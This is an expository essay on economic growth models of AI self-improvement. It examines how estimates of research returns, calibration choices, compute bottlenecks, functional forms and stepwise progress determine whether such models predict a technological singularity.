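This method does not require knowing λ, β or δ separately. Suppose that each year the efficiency of AI software triples and research input grows 2.5-fold. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these multiples, 1.10 and 0.92. Their ratio is 1.2, which is above 1, so the equation has a finite-time singularity if AI takes over the research. If research input grows fourfold instead, its growth rate is 1.39 and the ratio is 0.79, so progress slows down after automation.

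Both versions of the input are realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the computing power used to train AI models four- to fivefold. A modeller who counts people may therefore predict a singularity when one who counts computing power does not, even if they agree on how fast software improves.

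Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. Growth in the United States did not speed up as research effort rose, so research productivity must have fallen. They found that it halved every 13 years. In their data for 1948 to 2014, research input grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain, grew by 1.41 per cent a year. Dividing total factor productivity growth by research input growth gives an estimate of 0.27 for λ/β. With a slightly different method, and assuming that λ = 1, they put β at about 3.1 and λ/β at 0.32.

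Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but not that λ/β is below 1. For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 22 times over those roughly 45 years, while research effort doubled only about four times, which puts λ/β at roughly 5. A conference draft of the same paper gave the increase in researchers as more than 75-fold. Chip density followed the same trend in both versions, so the difference must come from how the economists measured research effort. With the draft's figure, λ/β is about 3.5, which is still far above 1.

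### Estimating the exponents from the whole record

Dividing growth rates uses only the first and last years of data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, also use the years in between. They add random shocks to Jones's equation and find the values of λ and β that make the recorded history most likely. For the US data this gives λ/β = 0.25, close to the figures from dividing growth rates.

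The separate exponents are much less certain. The estimate of β is 5.4 with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 2.5, and the estimate of λ is 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. Productivity and research input both rose over the period, with a correlation of 0.97, so their effects are hard to separate. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

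They also tested whether research input affects productivity at all. If λ were zero, a difference in fit at least as large as the one they found would still arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time, so they could not rule out zero. A poor measure of research is a more likely explanation than research having no effect, since they measured it as spending on intellectual property divided by the average earnings of male graduates. Still, anyone who trusts the figure of 0.32 needs other reasons to believe that this kind of research drives this kind of productivity.

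The data for Stockfish, a free chess program, are better. Its developers test proposed changes in millions of games, and Erdil and colleagues use the number of tests per day as research input. They measure output by converting improvements in playing strength into the computing an older version would need to play equally well. The estimates of the separate exponents are fairly precise (λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48), and the evidence that input matters is much stronger. The estimated ratio λ/β is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true ratio could still be above 1.

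Dividing Stockfish's annual efficiency growth of 55 per cent by its annual testing growth of 23 per cent would have given a λ/β of 2.4, very different from the fitted value. This method fails because it assumes steady growth. If the fitted exponents are right, 23 per cent more testing each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. With efficiency growing at 55 per cent, improvements were becoming harder to find faster than the extra testing could make up for, so efficiency growth should have been slowing.

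| Field | Measure of research input | λ/β from dividing growth rates | λ/β from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Spending divided by graduate earnings | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Logic solvers | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
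| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run rate of progress for each of the last four fields, so they combined each rate with broad initial assumptions about the parameters. The brackets show 90 per cent ranges. Only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. One observation per field is not enough to test whether Jones's equation suits that field.

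Even in Stockfish's better record, progress may drive research input as well as the other way round, because volunteers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly. More precise data would not solve this problem. Economists usually deal with it by finding something that affects the input and influences progress only through that input. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor but did not find one.

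Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson study AI software in their 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites their work and that of Erdil and colleagues for the finding that β is positive in software. Better algorithms would therefore not make progress accelerate unless AI also added to the research workforce.

Measuring output differently can even change the finding that β is positive. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (Porter and Stern, 2000) counts US patents granted to foreign establishments. It finds that a country's research productivity rises in proportion to the stock of ideas already discovered, which means β = 0. In that case, λ/β has no finite value, and any lasting rise in research input permanently speeds up progress. This result and that of Bloom and colleagues could both be right if each new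 patent adds less to productivity than the last, because patents can then keep pace with the stock of ideas while economic growth does not.

### Calibration and its critics

The figure of 0.32 is partly calibrated, since it assumes λ = 1 and then takes the β that fits the history. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott defended calibration in a 1996 debate with two other economists in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. They compared a model to a thermometer, which is marked at 0 degrees in icy water and 100 in boiling water and can then be used to measure temperatures in between. Similarly, an economist sets a model's parameters to match a few well-established facts, then uses the model to answer a question that nobody can settle by direct observation. Matching those facts does not test the theory, so the economist needs other reasons to trust it.

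Lars Hansen and James Heckman thought the line between calibration and estimation was largely artificial. Someone who picks a parameter to match an average has estimated it, usually without giving a margin of error. They also doubted that studies of people and firms had given economists a stock of reliable values that would fit any model of a whole economy. For example, a study of how individual workers respond to wages may measure something different from the response of total employment, even if both are called labour supply.

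Kydland and Prescott's thermometer comparison is less reassuring for models of a singularity. A thermometer can be calibrated at two marks because mercury expands almost evenly between them. The research input measured by Bloom and colleagues grew by about 5 per cent a year, whereas a modeller of automated research needs to predict the effect of input multiplying many times over in a few years. Calibration can show which parameter values are consistent with the past, but the modeller still has to argue that the relation will hold so far outside that experience.

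A single fact can also fix only the ratio of two parameters, not their separate values. The pairs λ = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 both give λ/β = 1.25, so they fit the same two steady growth rates equally well. But the growth exponent, r = 1 + λ − β, is 1.2 for the first pair and 1.1 for the second. If technology initially grows at 10 per cent a year after automation, the singularity comes 50 years after automation with the first pair and 100 years after with the second. Evidence on the ratio therefore helps determine whether the equation has a singularity, but the date depends on the separate values of λ and β, which the US record hardly identifies.

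*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, makes a similar complaint about calibration. It describes calibrating growth models on historical data as often "little more than an exercise in curve fitting", and points out that economists still disagree about which model explains why some countries grow faster than others. It also predicts that the return of 0.32 will fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. That is possible, but it too is a forecast, and the essay gives no measurement of how quickly the return would fall.

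### Values borrowed from other work

The FAI essay responded to a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that applied the 0.32 estimate to a model of the whole economy. In that model, people can reinvest output in more machines and AI workers, output scales with these inputs to the power α, and research effort grows with the economy. Growth then explodes if α + λ/β is above 1, because better technology and more machines reinforce each other. With λ/β = 0.32, α must exceed 0.68, which Erdil and Besiroglu considered easy to satisfy. With the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues later obtained from the same data, α would have to exceed 0.75.

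Borrowing a value from an earlier study spares a modeller from choosing one to suit the conclusion, and it makes results easier to compare. But the value depends on the earlier study's assumptions, in this case λ = 1 and a doubtful measure of research, and readers of the new model may never see them. The modeller also has to choose which study to use. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists the earlier estimates behind its choice of parameters. In these estimates, the exponent on existing ideas, 1 − β in Jones's notation, ranges from 0.02 to 1.44. At the bottom of this range, existing ideas barely help researchers find new ones. Above 1, technology would grow explosively even with a fixed number of human researchers. Porter and Stern's study alone gives values from 0.02 to 0.90 in one version of its model and from 0.84 to 1.19 in another.

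Sometimes a parameter value is borrowed from a statistic that measures something else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.7 to describe how much research effort increases with cognitive labour. The value comes from official US statistics, in which labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. A spending share can be used this way because a company that spends its budget efficiently will spend 70 per cent of it on an input if 1 per cent more of that input adds 0.7 per cent to the result. The paper acknowledges that cognitive labour is not the same as human labour, but argues that AI might also do some of the work that now counts as other spending.

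If cognitive labour has an exponent of 0.7 in the software feedback loop and computing power stays fixed, growth explodes only when λ/β is above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The ratio of 1.2 in the earlier illustration would no longer be enough. A bigger assumption is that labour's share stays at 70 per cent when AI makes labour abundant, which holds only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimate it at 0.7 to 0.8 between research equipment and research labour in the United States, with patent applications as the output. At that level, equipment would gradually become the limit on research. Showing that this applies to AI companies, whose main equipment is computers, would require evidence from those companies.

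### Can researchers make up for a lack of computing power?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether AI that can do a researcher's job would set off an explosion in software if computing power stayed fixed. In their model, algorithms improve through human or AI labour and the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is above 1, clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments, and λ/β above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, computing power eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

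The data come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. The method estimates σ from how much more computing firms buy per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. If its relative price halves, a firm with σ = 2 will quadruple its computing per employee, while one with σ = 0.5 will raise it by only 41 per cent. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and computing per employee rose more than proportionally. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that computing power would not prevent an explosion.

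Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As AI models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful, so perhaps the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Suppose that the price of a unit of computing halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much computing. A full-scale experiment then costs five times as much. If wages have only doubled, experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, even though computing has become cheaper. Firms nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, which under this assumption suggests that they could not easily substitute researchers for experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour and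 experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as a unit of research computing. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. The first version has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result.

For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, as one news report indicated for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant in their data, puts training computing on both sides of the calculation, and leaves little to explain except the number of employees. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different figure for OpenAI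 in 2024, with 90 per cent of research and development computing going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A ratio that changed over the years could affect σ, but a constant error in the ratio would not, because the method depends on changes.

The first estimate is not very stable either. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and calculating computing prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, and in their model computing power becomes a bottleneck below 1.

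*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites Whitfill and Wu on the possible bottleneck but leaves the matter open, modelling only whether AI labour can replace human labour. This is reasonable for a parameter that nobody has measured well, as long as readers do not take the model's conditions for an explosion as sufficient in the real world.

### A calculation with a missing number

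*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, avoids choosing σ by following the feedback loop through three stages: more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. For each stage, the economists ask by what percentage the result rises when the cause rises by 1 per cent. If the product of the three numbers is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power.

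The value for the first stage is the same quantity as λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. For the second stage, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. They define capability as the exponential of this score and obtain a value of 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. They have almost no evidence for the third stage, so they calculate the value that would make the product of all three equal 1. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 = 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. The seven points gained from tripling efficiency would then roughly triple research effort, which would triple efficiency again.

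| Quantity | Value used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year | Estimate for the main stage of training language models; other estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold |
| Growth of research staff | 3-fold a year | Estimates of 2- to 3-fold, from headcounts that include other employees |
| Growth of computing for experiments | 3-fold a year | Growth of the world's total stock of AI chips |
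| Growth of computing for AI that does research | Left out | No usable figures; assumed to be a small share of spending |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | 6.5 | Measured effect of more training computing; assumes better algorithms have the same effect |
| Effect of capability on research effort | Unknown | Almost none |

Cunningham and colleagues use expert judgement to assess whether AI has reached the threshold. In a survey, engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 points on the index over roughly the same period. If the productivity gain was fourfold, each point added about 9 per cent, well below 15 per cent. To meet the threshold on average, the engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

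Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers' figure is probably too high. They also cite a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That would make the effect 2 to 4 per cent a point. People also tend to report how much faster they do their own tasks, but research effort as a whole rises less because it also depends on computing power. These errors all mean that the real effect is smaller than estimated, which strengthens the conclusion that AI had not crossed the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, so the latest models could have a larger effect, closer to the threshold.

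The threshold is less certain. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the highest estimate in the table, and research effort still triples, the first number becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The engineers' 4-fold gain would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but METR's figures would not be. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on both the parameter they could not measure and another whose published estimates differ greatly.

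They also mention another way to estimate the missing number, which provides a check. If AI does research in proportion to the computing power it runs on, multiplied by its capability raised to some exponent, then the effect of capability equals that exponent times the share of research spending that goes to running AI. An estimate based on 2023 work puts the exponent between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, running AI would have to take up more than half of all research spending to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget on running AI would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

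In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress. Their caution about the number is justified, but the calculation is still useful because it shows what to measure and how large the answer would have to be.

Expert judgement can help justify a parameter value if the experts answer questions about things they have seen. Forecasts of the outcome are a poor substitute, because a modeller who chose parameters to reproduce them could not then present the model as independent support for them. In a 2025 METR study, for example, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. Cunningham and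 colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, σ is probably low. The answers would still be guesses, since few managers have seen one double while the other stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though this is more expensive.

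## What can justify the shape of an equation?

All of these estimates assume that Jones's equation has the right shape. Modellers may defend an equation's shape by saying that it is standard and easy to solve, that it follows from assumptions about single ideas or firms, that it reproduces steady growth, or that it approximates the true relation over some range. Each defence is harder to sustain in models of a singularity, because technology in them multiplies by thousands or billions, far beyond the range of the data.

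### Convention and ease of solution

Economists and computer scientists often choose an equation because they can solve it and already know how it behaves. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) openly made "maximal simplifying assumptions". He assumed that each extra unit of knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers instead create knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, dW/dt = e^W. With W = 0 at time 0, knowledge becomes infinite at time 1.

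Yudkowsky had written the same equation five months earlier, but this version gives a reason for the exponential. That reason assumes that constant human effort produced Moore's law, but the number of chip researchers rose many times over.

Convenience is a fair reason to start with an equation, but a simple form can imply answers to questions the modeller never considered. In Jones's equation, doubling the level of technology changes the speed of research by the same factor at every level. Ord points out that diminishing returns alone can therefore never stop progress. With β = 2 and a constant number of researchers, technology grows roughly as the square root of time, ever more slowly but without limit. No value of β produces a ceiling, so anyone who thinks AI software might run out of possible improvements needs a different equation.

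### Deriving an equation from single ideas

A better defence is to derive the equation from more basic assumptions. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw possible production techniques at random. Only a draw that beats the best existing technique counts as a breakthrough, so breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances.

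How much harder depends on how common very good ideas are. Suppose that the chance of an idea being better than x is x^(−m), which statisticians call a Pareto distribution. The best of N ideas is then typically about N^(1/m). With m = 2, a hundred times as many ideas make the best one ten times as good. If L researchers each draw one idea a year, N rises by L a year, and the level of technology A follows

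dA/dt = (1/m) L A^(1−m).

This is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = m. The power of A is no longer a guess, and β now measures how rare exceptional ideas are, which researchers could study without economic growth data.

A different distribution gives a different equation. If the chance that an idea beats x falls exponentially, as e^(−x), the best of N ideas is only about ln N, and dA/dt = L e^(−A). With a constant number of researchers, this is the equation contrasted earlier with Yudkowsky's. In this equation, existing technology makes further progress harder.

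Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, explains the difference by comparing heights with incomes. Imagine sampling Americans at random and recording the tallest person so far. As the record rises, a new record-holder is less likely to beat the old one by at least 5 per cent. For high incomes, that chance stays about the same however high the record is, which is the defining property of a Pareto distribution.

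Jones explains that growth in Kortum's model is steady only if the best ideas follow a Pareto distribution. If exceptional ideas are rarer, growth rates decline to zero. If they are more common, growth presumably accelerates, though Kortum did not analyse this case.

The evidence on real ideas does not settle which case applies. Jones reviews studies of patent values, drug profits and scientific publications. Some support a Pareto distribution, while in others it is hard to distinguish from a lognormal one, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In one study of German and American patents, a Pareto distribution fits the most valuable patents, but a lognormal seems to fit the whole range better.

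The two distributions have very different consequences for AI research. Suppose that AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to A. If the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution and m is below 1, technology accelerates to a singularity. If quality is instead lognormal, with a standard deviation of 3 in the natural logarithm, growth speeds up until the best idea is about 1,000 times as good as the median one, and slows down from then on. Data from the period of acceleration could easily look as if they came from a Pareto distribution.

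Jones notes that studies of this kind typically find values of m between 0.5 and 1.5. Even if the distribution is Pareto, some values in that range lead to a singularity and others to fading growth. These studies are also doubtful evidence about β, since a patent's value depends on the size of its market as well as on how much it improves technology. Estimates of β from US productivity data are much higher.

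Jones uses the same approach to derive the Cobb-Douglas production function. He treats each idea as a recipe that needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. A firm that acquires more machines per worker can switch to a recipe that suits its new proportions. If the qualities of the recipes follow independent Pareto distributions, the best available output is, on average, a Cobb-Douglas function of capital and labour. The economist Hendrik Houthakker had obtained a similar result in the 1950s by adding up the output of many firms, each with a fixed recipe and limited capacity.

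A good way to check an assumption made for convenience is to relax it in a simulation. Jones assumed fixed proportions, which made the algebra easier, but he calls this an "extreme assumption". He therefore ran a simulation that gave each recipe an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and let firms combine two recipes. With the parameters he chose, the theory implies a capital exponent of 1/3, and 1,000 simulated points gave an estimate of 0.325 with a standard error of 0.006.

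But Jones drew his simulated amounts of capital per worker only from the range that the discovered recipes covered. Beyond the most capital-intensive recipe, a firm has no better recipe to switch to, and the elasticity of 0.5 applies, so extra capital soon adds almost nothing. Anyone who models robots multiplying within a few years therefore also has to explain how quickly people or machines find ways to use so many of them.

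Both derivations still require a choice of functional form, but the choice is about the distribution of ideas instead of the whole economy. This is an improvement because the new choice is easier to test. However, part of Jones's case for the Pareto distribution is that steady growth requires it, and that argument is only as strong as the reason for wanting the model to produce steady growth.

### Reproducing steady growth

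Economists have a decent reason for wanting a model to produce steady growth, since income per person in the United States grew at a fairly steady rate for more than a century. But this requirement is very restrictive. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that steady growth in the standard model with capital and labour requires either a Cobb-Douglas production function or technology that improves only the effectiveness of labour. In dA/dt = kA^r with a constant k, steady growth requires r to be exactly 1.

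Jones's semi-endogenous model avoids the second condition by assuming that the number of researchers grows exponentially, but that is also a knife-edge assumption. *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (Growiec 2010) recounts a dispute about it. Jones defended exponential population growth as a biological fact, since people reproduce in proportion to their number. Solow doubted this because birth rates in rich societies depend on social conditions and may well depend on population size.

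Growiec proved that a less demanding pattern would not remove the problem. If a modeller requires the economy to follow a smooth pattern chosen in advance, only special equations will produce it, and an arbitrarily small change to them can destroy the pattern. This holds for any such pattern, including exponential growth, an S-shaped curve and growth whose rate declines by a fixed rule.

To prove this, we can add a tiny constant to an equation whose solution follows the pattern. The old path then no longer satisfies the equation. By itself this is not very worrying. If dX/dt = 0.02X becomes 0.02X + 0.0001, growth from X = 1 starts at 2.01 per cent a year instead of 2 and then approaches 2 per cent. The growth rate is no longer exactly constant, but it barely changes.

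Growiec's result on unlimited growth is more serious. He showed that if a model has growth that continues for ever without reaching infinity at a finite date, adding a suitable small term can turn it into a model with a ceiling or one with a singularity. For example, take

dX/dt = 0.02X + φX²,

starting from X = 1. If φ is zero, growth is 2 per cent a year for ever. If φ is one millionth, X becomes infinite after about 495 years. If φ is minus one millionth, X levels off at 20,000. After 200 years, X in each of these cases is still within 0.3 per cent of the exponential path, so even two centuries of very good data could not tell the three equations apart.

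Within the family dA/dt = kA^r, only steady growth needs an exact value of r, which greatly weakens the complaint that explosive models are the finely tuned ones. But small changes to the equation can also eliminate explosive growth. Subtracting a small term such as 0.000001A³ from the right side of dA/dt = A² caps A at one million and removes the singularity. (Growiec's theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the original path continues for all time.) Defenders of either kind of model therefore have to say which extra terms are plausible and when they would start to matter.

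Growiec offers three ways to read his results without choosing between them. The first is that only limited periods matter, so modellers needn't worry about what an equation does in the infinite future. Growiec attributes this view to the economist Jonathan Temple, who defends restrictive assumptions as a way to set aside matters irrelevant to the question. The second is that knife-edge conditions are unavoidable, so pointing them out is a poor criticism of a model. The third is that models built to reproduce economy-wide patterns are flawed, and that economists should instead build models from data on people and firms.

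Temple's defence works well for ordinary growth. At 2 per cent a year, technology rises about sevenfold in a century, so a small extra term has little room to grow. The defence works much less well for a singularity, because the size of the neglected terms depends on how far technology rises, and a model of explosive growth covers an enormous range in a short time. The third reading is attractive for the same reason, but Kortum's model shows its limits, because even with data on single ideas the modeller still has to decide what the rarest ideas look like.

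### A power law as a local approximation

Almost any smooth relation looks like a power law over a small enough range. If dA/dt = f(A), and raising A by 1 per cent from its current level A₀ raises the speed of progress by r per cent, then near that level

f(A) ≈ f(A₀)(A/A₀)^r.

A modeller who uses a power law to predict slightly better AI systems can rely on this fact alone. But predicting a singularity requires r to stay above 1, or at least not to fall too far, as A grows without limit, and that doesn't follow from calculus.

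The research equation shows how the local exponent can change. Ord obtained r = 1 + λ − β from Jones's equation by setting AI labour equal to computing power times efficiency, L = CA. This substitution is reasonable if A measures efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. But the substitution also assumes that AI already does all the work.

Suppose instead that human researchers H work alongside the AI systems, so L = H + CA, and let s be the AI share of this labour. The local exponent is then 1 − β + λs. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, it is 0.6 when AI does a tenth of the work, 1 when it does half, and 1.5 when it does everything. Someone who measured the exponent early would predict slowing growth, even though the equation has a singularity. A measurement can also wrongly suggest a singularity. For dA/dt = A² − A³/1000, the local exponent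 at A = 10 is 1.99, but A never passes 1,000.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how little the present trend reveals about later growth. In its model, the growth rate of AI depends on the intelligence of the engineers. Human engineers have constant intelligence, so AI improves exponentially until it matches them and does the engineering itself. As an illustration, Kendiukhov assumes that AI improves by 59 per cent a year and, from a crude comparison of processing speeds, that people are 100 times as intelligent as machines. AI then catches up after ten years.

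What happens next depends on how an engineer's intelligence affects the growth rate. The assumptions below all fit the same 59 per cent trend, because the modeller can adjust the constant k to match.

| Growth rate depends on | Equation after AI takes over | Time from takeover to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | dA/dt = kA² | 2.2 years |
| Its square root | dA/dt = kA^1.5 | 4.3 years |
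| Its tenth root | dA/dt = kA^1.1 | 22 years |
| Its logarithm | dA/dt = kA·log(A) | Never |

Kendiukhov suggests watching for acceleration while AI is still only helping human engineers. This would provide some evidence if researchers could also measure how much of the work AI was doing. Ord is more pessimistic, arguing that without strong assumptions about the functional form, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. A local exponent above 1 is still limited evidence for a singularity, but later growth can always produce or prevent one, whatever the earlier growth looked like.

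### Which equations reach infinity?

Ord gives a test that works for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), provided that f(A) stays positive. Progress at speed f(A) takes 1/f(A) units of time for each unit of A. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

The equation has a singularity at t* if the integral is finite; otherwise, A stays finite at every date. For f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the integral is 1. For f(A) = A, the integral is the logarithm of A, which grows without limit, so exponential growth never produces a singularity.

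The test reveals a kind of growth that power laws leave out. For f(A) = A·log(A), the integral is log(log(A)). This grows extremely slowly but also has no limit. The solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t),

a double exponential. Starting from A = 2.72, technology reaches 15 at time 1, about 1,600 at time 2 and over 500 million at time 3. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so growth is explosive, but no singularity ever comes. Growiec had used the same example to correct Solow, who wrote in 1994 that capital would become infinite in finite time if its growth rate rose with the amount of capital.

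The case for this equation is that A and log(A) may come from different sources. Ord imagines that A is the number of AI researchers and that each one contributes in proportion to log(A), because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. He later found that Ray Kurzweil had made the same argument in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. In *SingularityisNear Appendix*, which accompanies his book, Kurzweil describes the logarithm as a network effect. He adds that past trends match a double exponential, and that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy.

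Kurzweil supports the logarithm with an argument about how research works. His objection to infinity is weaker, because a double exponential also eventually exceeds any physical limit. In the example above, A passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, a little after time 5. So if finite resources rule out a power above 1, they also rule out A·log(A) as a permanent law.

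Small changes to an equation's form can also determine whether it has a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that dx/dt = x(1 + log(x)) has no singularity, but that squaring the bracketed term produces one at time 1. Ord agrees that the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily move research out of it. However, he rejects the usual argument that growth within this range is improbable. A modeller who assumes a power law and treats every value of r as possible assigns A·log(A) zero probability, but only because the assumed form excludes it.

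For practical purposes, whether an equation has a singularity may matter less than how fast it grows over realistic levels of technology. For example, if A starts at 2.72, dA/dt = A^1.1 has a singularity at about time 9 and reaches 10^20 just before then. dA/dt = A·log(A) has no singularity, but it reaches 10^20 before time 4. The power law's growth rate overtakes that of A·log(A) when A is about 3 × 10^15. An argument about which equation has a singularity can therefore depend entirely on levels of technology at which both equations have probably stopped being accurate.

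### Progress in steps

All these equations let each improvement start speeding up research immediately. In reality, an AI company has to design, train and test a new system before it can use that system to build the next. Ord therefore also studies equations in which progress comes in steps. The difference shows up clearly with dA/dt = A², which starts from 1 and becomes infinite at time 1. The stepwise version adds A² to A at each step, giving

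1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, …

The next number is over 3 million. Growth is still explosive, but every number is finite, and if each step takes the same time, only a finite number of steps fit before any date. This is true for any formula for the size of the improvement that gives finite values.

A stepwise model can have a singularity only if its steps get shorter. Ord calls the time taken by the nth trip around the feedback loop the generation time, Tₙ. He proves that a stepwise model has a singularity exactly when the total T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and A grows without limit as the steps continue. In Yudkowsky's Moore's law argument, each step takes half as long as the last, so the total is finite and there is still a singularity. If the nth step takes 1/n years, the total has no limit and there is no singularity, however large the improvements are.

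The size of each improvement matters little. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, and A becomes infinite after about 101 months. But by month 50, A has risen by only about 69, and each loop must take less than 10^−23 seconds, which is too short for any physical process of research.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. One loop, developing the next technology for printing chips, can take decades, and another, developing better methods for the main stage of training, takes months. An AI can revise the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects such revisions to soon stop yielding improvements if the underlying model stays the same. He argues that each loop has a minimum time, even if AI can shorten the loop greatly. Growth would then accelerate while the loops got shorter, settle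 at a fast exponential rate if each loop improved AI by the same percentage, and finally level off as improvements ran out.

The argument is plausible, but Ord gives no measurements of how generation times have changed, and he suggests that governments require the leading companies to report them. Running many overlapping projects, so that improvements arrive almost continuously, does not by itself restore the singularity. If today's progress depends on the level of technology a fixed time ago, the speed of progress over the next period of that length is already determined and finite, and the same is true of every later period.

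The length of a step relative to the time to the singularity in the continuous equation matters a lot. The table again uses dA/dt = A² with a starting level of 1, and multiplies the improvement by the step length.

| Time | Continuous | Steps of 0.1 | Steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.29 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.13 | 2 |
| 1.5 | – | about 16,000 | 2 |
| 1.7 | – | about 70 trillion | 2 |

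If one unit of time is ten years, steps of 0.1 mean a new generation every year. The singularity disappears, but technology still rises to about 70 trillion times its starting level by year 17. If a new generation comes only every ten years, technology has only doubled by then. Ord's result is therefore a strong objection to using t* as a date, but it gives little reason to expect slow progress when generations are short.

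### The choice of yardstick

The shape of an equation also depends on how the modeller measures technology. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard scale of playing strength. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one.

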